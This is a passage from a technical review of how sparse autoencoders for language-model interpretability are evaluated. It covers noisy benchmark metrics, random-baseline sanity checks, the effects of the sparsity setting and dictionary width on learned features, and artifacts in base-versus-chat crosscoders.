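Reconstruction, both versions of probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL improved with more training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the experimenter switched off 50 or more latents. SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs, even at the usual setting of ten latents. A researcher who used these TPP or SCR scores to decide when to stop training would stop while the other metrics were still improving.

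This trend counts against the metrics only if longer training improves the property of an SAE that they measure. The trend alone can't rule out other explanations. For example, training might spread a concept over more latents, in which case a metric that removes a fixed number of latents should fall.

To measure how well each metric separates SAEs that differ a lot, Chanin divided the spread between the same four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for explained variance, about 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 3 to 4 for the original probing test and 1.8 for automated interpretation. For the two halves of RAVEL it was 1.0 or less, so picking the best SAE from a single checkpoint would be close to random.

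Neighbouring points in a sweep are usually much more alike than a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE are. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested dictionary sizes sampled at each training step, and repeated each with three training seeds. Chanin then split the variation in every score into parts due to the setting, the training seed and fluctuation between checkpoints.

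The setting explained more than 20% of the variation for only 7 of 34 scores, a level that pure noise reaches less than once in a thousand simulations. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the number of latents in use. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL average. For one-latent probing on the original datasets, the setting explained 5% of the variation and the training seed explained 71%.

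Different metrics also stopped agreeing when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between metrics (1 means identical rankings) was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs but 0.08 across the four similar ones. One-latent and ten-latent probing, versions of the same test, had a correlation of −0.4. Any single correlation is imprecise with only four SAEs to rank, but the overall disagreement means that a researcher who reports one metric from one training run can easily report a trend that would reverse under another metric.

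### Comparing the scores with known quality

The third test used SAEs whose true quality is known. Chanin trained 35 of them on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic generator with hierarchical and correlated features, using five architectures at seven L0 values, then scored them with imitation versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. RAVEL and automated interpretation need real text or a real language model, so their validity has not been tested against SAEs of known quality.

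The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the MCC, which measures how well an SAE's decoder matches the true features. The probing and TPP rows refer to features common enough for the SAE to have room for them.

| Metric | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

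Sparse probing measures SAE quality reasonably well, but its scores saturate early, so it stops distinguishing between good SAEs. When the probe used 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR looks acceptable when the experimenter removes ten latents, but better SAEs score worse when many are removed. Even with ten removed, a perfect SAE, whose decoder is the true features and whose activations are their true strengths, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation with MCC also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 across three other versions of the synthetic data with different feature frequencies or strengths, though each version had only five trained SAEs.

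TPP at its usual setting does not correlate with MCC. It tracked quality better (0.42) on rare features that the SAE had no room to represent, where a good metric should have detected nothing. Larger removals raise its correlation with MCC, but at those settings the score also fell during training.

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. This weakens one of SAEBench's main results, because SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came out ahead. SAEBench had also listed SCR among the metrics with the clearest differences between architectures.

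Yet SCR has a strength that some better-behaved metrics lack. Chanin made two deliberately damaged versions of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's columns, so that every latent pointed in the wrong direction. The other had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 latents | sae-probes | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
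|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated interpretation depend only on when a latent fires, so they cannot detect a wrong decoder direction. Good scores on them therefore don't show that decoder directions will work for steering. RAVEL and SCR scores dropped sharply. TPP also dropped, but that drop is less certain because the intact SAE's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029. RAVEL is the only metric in the audit that uses the decoder and has low noise, so it complements sae-probes well. However, SAEBench supplies RAVEL prompts only for Gemma 2 2B, so using RAVEL in a sweep over subject models takes extra work.

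### Automated interpretation depends on the pipeline

Researchers use automated interpretation more than most other metrics because it needs no labelled concepts and can cover millions of latents. They must also choose the text collection, the examples to show, the model that writes descriptions, and the wording. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied these choices one at a time for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents per experiment.

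They compared four ways to score a description. Simulation predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Detection, which is close to SAEBench's version, predicts which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, a model predicts whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the latent. Purity measures whether the latent's strongest activations occur only on texts that match the description.

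Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

intraclass correlation = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A value near 1 means that a latent's score stays about the same when the pipeline changes. Values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor. Each cell in the table gives the value for Pythia-160M first, then the value for Apertus-8B.

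| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

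Rewording a description mostly left its score unchanged, except under fuzzing. Drawing different examples from the same text collection changed the scores of individual latents almost completely. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Someone who uses these scores to pick the "most interpretable" latents for a steering experiment may therefore be picking at random.

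Some of the effect of the text collection may reflect real specialisation, since a latent for programming syntax would rarely activate on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections, so specialisation is a less convincing explanation there. The intraclass correlation is also an imperfect measure of noise, because it will be low if all latents are about equally interpretable, even when the noise is small.

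SAE architecture explained little of the variation in any score. Its largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the text collection explained 50%. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw explained 59% and architecture less than 7%.

In Chanin's audit, automated interpretation had a standard deviation of only 0.004 because scores were averaged over 1,000 latents, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 32. van der Ben and colleagues likewise found that averages were much steadier than the scores of single latents. Reporting averages in a sweep therefore removes most of the noise from random draws, but not a shift that affects all latents together. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the text collection, and mean simulation scores from 0.567 to 0.705. Two papers that used different collections could report differences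 this large between identical SAEs.

A sweep can avoid the problem by using the same text, the same describing model and the same prompt at every setting. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before interpreting individual latents, to check that the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and that the top latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Their experiments used a single scoring model and one layer per subject model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other pipelines.

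### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a metric is to apply it to something that cannot have learned what the metric is supposed to detect. Researchers had already used this idea to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones and found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed, so those maps cannot be explaining what the classifier learned.

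*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same reasoning to parts of the SAE. On real models, it compares ordinary SAEs with three kinds that are partly random:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher.
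- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's directions stay random, so that training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The experimenters trained all four kinds on the same 500 million tokens, with 32 latents per dimension of the subject model. The paper highlights results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160. The best random baseline scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 on one-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

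These comparisons pick the best baseline separately for each metric. The full results are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on one-latent probing but does much worse on RAVEL, while the reverse is true of the soft-frozen decoder. The paper reports 30 significance tests per metric, across three layers in two subject models. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the tests could easily have missed some real differences, so many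 of these results can fairly be called close but not equal.

The probing result is still a serious problem for that metric. Guessing gives 0.5, so the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The likely reason is that, with 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the metric selects the best one. Karvonen and colleagues report that the best single dimension of the raw activations at the same layer reaches 0.65, so even the trained SAE's lead over using no SAE is modest.

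The baselines are also only partly random. The frozen decoder's directions in the table come from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they contain some information about the subject model. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance falls from 0.57 to 0.43 and its probing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67.

The soft-frozen SAE has considerable room to learn. The paper calculates that a random starting direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of a given feature, and concludes that the SAE can hardly align with features beyond chance. But partial alignment remains possible. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature f. A latent can keep 0.8 of its starting direction r and add 0.6 of f:

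v = 0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has length 1, satisfies the constraint, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The near-tie on RAVEL therefore does not show that random directions are enough for editing facts. By the same calculation, a stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of at most 0.31. The RAVEL score at that limit was 0.68, so the metric is not very sensitive to how closely the directions match.

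RAVEL did not separate the SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where all of them, trained or partly random, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit with no effect would score about the same, so the tie may only mean that none of the edits worked. One-latent probing separated the SAEs better at this layer than at layer 12. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81 against 0.76 for the best baseline, and the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 against 0.74.

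The automated interpretation result comes from one run with 200 latents per SAE. The soft-frozen SAE scored nearly as well as the trained one, and even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The paper's examples of interpretable latents from partly random SAEs include latents for expressions of future deadlines and for words about kindness.

### SAEs on randomly initialised transformers

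One can also train the SAE normally, with no parts frozen, on a subject model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained model, on the same model before training, and on versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one of these versions, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

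As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, which removed any consistent information about the text. The interpretation scores fell to about chance. Scores on the randomised models were much closer to those on the trained model, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model the two largely overlapped. The gap was larger for the smallest models. Explained variance followed a similar pattern.

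The main results use fuzzing, the least reliable method in van der Ben and colleagues' comparison, and only 100 latents per SAE. But detection scores looked similar, and the control shows that the scores could drop when the input had no structure.

An explanation is that a random network passes on the structure of its input. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sparse sum of features, x = Dz plus noise, where z has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

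Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The result is still a sparse sum with the same z, but with new directions WD. An SAE could therefore recover the original features, such as the identity of the current token, even if the layer has learned nothing. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that random layers with nonlinearities produce output that looks sparser than their input, even when the input is unstructured noise. They did not establish which effect matters more in the transformers.

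If this is right, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. Random networks do carry information about individual words, and a latent that fires on a single word is easy to explain. Its high score would therefore not show that the latent reflects something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised models when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each latent, using the entropy of its activations over tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of three bits. On the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. On the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. High entropy is informative when a latent also has a good interpretation score, because the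 latent is then both easy to describe and not tied to a single token. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, since the control with meaningless inputs also had it.

### What a near-tie shows

When an SAE with a random part scores almost as well as a trained one, or an SAE scores almost as well on a random subject model as on a trained one, a high score on that metric is no longer good evidence that training found meaningful features. Two SAEs can still get the same score for different reasons. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, latents from random and trained networks were equally easy to describe, but those from the random networks represented simpler things. Both teams say their results do not show that SAEs learn nothing.

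One defence of SAEs is that features may be spread over groups of latents, so tests of single latents miss what training achieves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* replies that with five latents, the best baseline is still only 3–8% below the trained SAE. It adds that researchers label and steer latents individually, so an SAE whose latents were meaningful only in groups would not suit their purposes. The second point is strong, but the first understates the difference. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the five-latent gap for BatchTopK is 0.05, about three standard errors, whereas the one-latent gap is less than two standard errors, so the defenders are right that the choice of test matters here.

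Trained networks have also clearly done better than random ones in other settings. Heap and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which interpretation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and work on models trained on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from the trained model. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork by a knight, are not necessarily sparse in the input, so a random network cannot simply pass them on. This suggests that a better test would use concepts that the subject model has to compute rather than ones that can be read off individual tokens.

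Comparing against random SAEs is useful in sweeps even when the trained SAE scores higher. Suppose one-latent probing accuracy rises as the dictionary gets wider. A wider random dictionary also offers more chances of a lucky match, so accuracy could rise even if the SAE has learned nothing better. Running the baseline at every width shows how much of the increase is due to luck. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks* took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, and adding all three baselines would quadruple the training time of a sweep. Using only the strongest baseline for the chosen metric would double it instead.

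## Varying the sparsity setting and dictionary width

Papers that introduce a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually plot L0 against reconstruction error. The researchers train several SAEs of each kind at different L0 values, draw one curve per kind, and judge the kind with the lowest curve to be the best. They treat L0 as a free choice between shorter explanations of each activation (lower L0) and more accurate reconstructions (higher L0).

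*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found, in tests on synthetic data, that changing L0 changes the directions in an SAE's dictionary as well as how many latents fire. Researchers had expected the directions to stay the same. That expectation, and the fact that training minimises reconstruction error, made it seem sound to treat an SAE with lower error at the same L0 as the better one.

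### Setting L0 too low

The smallest test has five features at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features active per input, is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. BatchTopK fixes only the average L0, which can be fractional, and the experimenters next set it to 1.8. They started this SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the four features other than f₀ each took on a component of f₀ but none of one another's features. The component was negative when the correlation was negative and absent when there was no correlation. Mixing increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

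The negative pieces may matter most for language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. A latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push the subject model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with SAEs has had disappointing results.

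A larger test has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and frequencies that fall from 34.5% to 5%. The true L0 is 11.

| L0 of the SAE | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and latents for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features |
| 18 | Many correct latents, and others that mix features |

The features do not overlap and the SAE has one latent for each, so neither superposition nor a shortage of latents can explain the failures. Even with the right L0, three architectures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recovered almost nothing from much more crowded data.

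### Why training moves away from the correct features

For the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a correct SAE by hand, using the true features as its decoder and allowing an average of only five active latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE they had trained at an L0 of 5, which had mixed latents. The correct SAE must leave out about six of the eleven features in an average input. A mixed latent recovers part of what is missing because it contains some of the features that usually occur with its main one.

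Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they are active. Only f₁ is active with probability P₁, only f₂ with probability P₂, and both with probability P₁₂. The SAE has two latents and no bias terms, and can use one latent per input. Keep the second latent at f₂, and tilt the first by an angle θ towards f₂:

l₁ = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

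When only f₁ is active, the tilt causes a squared error of sin²θ. When only f₂ is active, the second latent reconstructs it perfectly. When both are active, the first latent fires and leaves an error of 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is therefore

P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂ (1 − sin 2θ)

With no tilt, the expected error is P₁₂. A small tilt θ removes about 2θP₁₂ of error and adds about θ²P₁, so some tilt always lowers the error if the two features ever occur together. The best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁. In the paper's numerical example, P₁ and P₁₂ are both 0.4 and f₂ never occurs alone. The correct latent has an expected error of 0.4, while a latent tilted by 32° has one of 0.15. If the second latent can also move, it can reduce the error to zero by becoming the sum of f₁ and f₂, like the "red triangle" latents described earlier.

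The paper proves that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is too low, so initializing the SAE with that dictionary does not help.

In this calculation, mixing requires only that the features sometimes occur together, whereas in the five-feature experiment it required a correlation. Bias terms probably explain the difference. An SAE's decoder bias can supply the average amount of f₂ on every input, so a latent only needs to correct for departures from that average. If a latent fires at a fixed strength whenever f₁ is active, and no other latent represents f₂, the amount of f₂ that minimises the squared error is

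P(f₂ active, given f₁ active) − P(f₂ active, given f₁ inactive)

This is positive for features that tend to occur together, negative for features that tend to exclude each other, and zero for independent features, which matches the experiments.

Below the true L0, a perfect SAE would have a higher reconstruction error than a trained one, so a researcher who relied on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction would reject the perfect SAE. The toy result gives no reason to distrust comparisons at the true L0, but nobody knows what the true L0 is for a language model.

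### Setting L0 too high

When L0 is too high, the SAE has more active latents than it needs and can reconstruct the same input well in several ways. For example, it can combine two latents that each contain part of a feature. The loss no longer favors the correct dictionary over the alternatives, but it does not push training away from the correct one either.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this asymmetry by changing L0 during training. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. Starting high and coming down seems safer when the right value is uncertain.

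JumpReLU SAEs may partly correct for a bad sparsity setting. On the same data, a wide range of sparsity coefficients produced an L0 close to 11. That experiment used a training recipe from Anthropic, and other recipes might give different results.

### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Mixing changes the decoder in a way that researchers can measure without knowing the true features. Suppose two latents should represent f₁ and f₂, but both also contain an amount a of f₀. Their directions are proportional to f₁ + af₀ and f₂ + af₀, and their cosine similarity is a²/(1 + a²). At a = 0.5 this is 0.2, compared with zero for latents without mixing.

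The score that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose is the average size of this similarity over all pairs of latents:

c = mean of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. To sweep L0 with this score, a researcher trains SAEs of the same width at a range of L0 values, scales each decoder column to length 1, computes the similarity of every pair, and plots the average against L0. No text or labels are necessary. On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the experimenters made the features overlap by squeezing them into 40 dimensions.

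A related check is to project the subject model's activations onto each decoder direction and plot a histogram of the results. A clean latent should have a projection near zero on most inputs. A latent that contains pieces of many features has small positive or negative projections on many inputs, which widens the peak around zero.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the pairwise score to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. For layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, the score had a clear minimum as L0 varied. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was almost flat over a long range of L0 but rose sharply at low L0. In both models, the steep rise began as L0 decreased below about 200, and sparse probing on more than 100 tasks also worked best around that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public collection, have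 an L0 below 100, even for much larger models.

That conclusion is plausible but goes well beyond the sweeps, which cover three layers of two small models. The score also has several weaknesses:

- A flat curve can rule out values that are much too low, but cannot identify the best one. The lowest point for Gemma's layer 5 lay somewhere in the flat region, so the experimenters had to judge by eye where the curve bends.
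- The answer depends on the architecture. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the score was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU SAEs also kept much better probing scores when L0 was very high.
- Different latents may need different settings. At an L0 of 750, the histogram for BatchTopK had a narrower peak around zero than at 200, but also a large hump of strong projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain its advantage here.
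- A low score does not show that the latents are correct. Random directions in Gemma's activation space would score only about 0.017. The score is useful for comparing SAEs within one sweep, but a random dictionary could do well on it.

The agreement with probing is encouraging, but both measures are imperfect. The layer 12 comparison used probes on 16 latents. In Chanin's later audit, such probes tracked true quality less well than probes on one or four latents.

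### Dictionaries that are too narrow

An SAE with too few latents mixes features for much the same reason as one with too low an L0. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this effect hedging. In the paper's simplest experiment, the SAE has a single latent for two features. The parent feature, f₁, is active on 25% of inputs. The child feature, f₂, is active on a fifth of those inputs and no others.

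The latent learned f₁ plus about a quarter as much of f₂. This is close to the ratio of 0.24 that the formula for the best tilt gives when P₁ = 0.20 and P₁₂ = 0.05, so that tan 2θ = 0.5.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not help in this case, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it contains f₂. It also did not help when the features tended to exclude each other and the latent contained a negative amount of f₂. It did help when the features were positively correlated and f₂ could also occur alone, because the mixed latent then fired on extra inputs. Giving the SAE a second latent solved the problem for both kinds of correlation, even with a weak penalty.

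To measure hedging in SAEs for real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They gave the same extra training to a copy without the new latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should move out of the old one. They therefore measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had shifted along those of the new latents, compared with the copy, and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions. A positive result indicates hedging.

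On Gemma 2 2B, hedging occurred at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. It weakened as the dictionary grew, and was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger ones. In a separate run, a latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents fired on style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

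L0 had only a small effect on this measure between about 5 and 200, apart from some extra hedging in BatchTopK SAEs at very low L0. This is compatible with the importance of L0 in *Sparse but Wrong*, because the measure detects only what old latents lose to new ones. If two old latents contain pieces of each other's features because L0 is too low, adding more latents may not remove those pieces.

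### Dictionaries that are too wide

More latents reduce hedging but create other problems, including feature splitting, in which a wide SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, a narrower SAE's single latent for dogs may be replaced by separate latents for different kinds of dog. This can help researchers who want fine distinctions, but those looking for the general concept may no longer find it in a single latent.

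Absorption is harder to notice because the affected latent looks correct on most examples. An SAE may have a latent that seems to represent cities in the United States but does not fire on New York or Detroit, because each has its own latent. A monitor that relied on the general latent would miss those two cities.

This happens because of the sparsity pressure. If an SAE has two latents that correctly represent the parent and child features from the hedging experiment, both fire when the child is active, and the average L0 is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the child's latent includes the parent's direction in its decoder, the parent's latent doesn't need to fire on those inputs. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the average L0 falls to 0.25. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they can use the freed slot for another latent and reconstruct better.

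| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction loss | Sparsity pressure |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Latents for the two features | Only one has a latent | Both have latents |
| Effect on the general latent | Contains part of the other feature | Fails to fire on some cases |
| Gets worse when | The dictionary is narrower | The dictionary is wider |

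Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. The same trade-off occurs within Matryoshka SAEs. Their nested dictionaries discourage absorption, but the smallest ones are prone to hedging because they are very narrow SAEs.

Hedging adds a positive amount of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount, so Chanin and colleagues balanced the two errors by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a test with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly correct latents. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

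The balanced Matryoshka SAE tested on Gemma 2 2B multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step from the outermost of five dictionaries to the innermost. A factor of about 0.75 gave better results on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an SAE with no inner dictionaries. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) results were better at higher factors, which was surprising because SCR and TPP should measure the same thing. Chanin's audit has since found both metrics unreliable, so the probing result is the better evidence for the balanced version.

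### Choosing width and L0 together

The best L0 depends on the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data. An SAE of that size works best when it represents the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active at once on average. The SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents and the lowest pairwise decoder score. Hedging remained even at this setting, because the other 25 features had no latents.

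A narrow SAE thus needs a lower L0 than a wide one for the same subject model. The L0 of about 200 for Gemma and Llama applies to dictionaries of 32,768 latents, so a researcher who changes the width should repeat the L0 sweep. Comparing two widths at the same L0 can also mislead, since that L0 may suit only one of them.

### A larger budget can make rare latents less stable

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that raising L0 in TopK SAEs, where k is the number of latents each input may use, may reduce sensitivity, the probability that a latent active on one text is still active on a paraphrase of it. This matters if most SAEs have too low an L0, since the obvious remedy is to raise it.

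They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small at three widths and three values of k, with three seeds for each combination. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

| Setting | Values | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by 15 percentage points as k rose and hardly changed with width. Reconstruction improved over the same range of k, with the error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89. Testing every combination of width and k matters because researchers often raise the two together. Doing so here would have shown the same decline in sensitivity, and they might have attributed it to width.

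The proposed explanation is that the encoder scores just above and just below the SAE's cutoff for keeping latents can be nearly equal, so a slight change in wording can change which latents are kept. The gap between the score of the last latent kept and that of the first one dropped was below 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. The one-eighth of latents closest to the cutoff dropped out on 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for the one-eighth furthest from it.

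This is good evidence that latents near the cutoff are fragile, but weaker evidence that raising k makes any given latent less reliable. A latent ranked 100th counts as active when k = 128 but not when k = 32, so the average could fall just because it includes more weak activations, even if the strongest latents remain as stable as before. Comparing only the top 32 latents at every k would help separate these explanations.

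Other details limit the result. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations of single tokens but measured sensitivity on averages over whole texts, which probably contain more weakly active features. Their group of rare latents excludes even rarer ones, which make up about 74% of the latents in use at the largest setting. They also report two sensitivities, 0.585 and 0.454, for what appear to be the same five SAEs. This difference is nearly as large as the effect of k, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

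They then tried to fix this by adding a loss term that keeps latents active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the term raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely worsened reconstruction. It helped only slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already above 0.9, and did not help on Gemma 2 9B.

The repair left the share of inputs with a crowded cutoff at about 54%. Another method halved that share but quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity. Crowding is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it is a poor measure to optimize during training.

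These findings can be consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*. A higher L0 may give latents more accurate directions and also let in weak activations that disappear when the input is paraphrased. A researcher could use the higher setting and give less weight to latents that barely passed the cutoff.

### Sparsity penalties and false differences between models

The way an SAE imposes sparsity can affect conclusions even at the same L0. One example comes from crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that researchers use to study how further training changes a model. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, such as a base model and the chat model trained from it. Each latent has one activation shared by both models but a separate decoder direction for each model. If a latent's base direction has length zero and its chat direction does not, the latent seems to represent something the model learned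 during chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that an L1 penalty can produce such latents when the concept exists in both models. The penalty on a latent with activation f is

λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

One problem is that the shrinkage described earlier can make a concept appear absent from a model that represents it. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. The loss for each model is smallest when the latent contributes the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. The latent then contributes 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base model.

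The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one shared latent or with two separate ones, one for the base model and one for the chat model. With two, the chat latent looks like something new, although the base model represents the same concept through the other latent. BatchTopK largely avoids both problems because it does not penalise the length of decoder directions, and two latents take up two places in its budget where a shared latent takes one.

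To detect false differences, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only latent and calculated how much of its chat direction would best explain the base model's activations. They then divided this by the best amount for the chat model. A ratio near zero supports a real difference, while a ratio near one means that the concept is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

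An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with an L0 of 100, were trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test of whether they really were. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer such latents, but most of them passed.

An intervention confirmed the difference. The experimenters took the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder that looked most specific to chat, judged by the length of their directions, and split them into a top and a bottom half. They added each half to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. At the start of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. For L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

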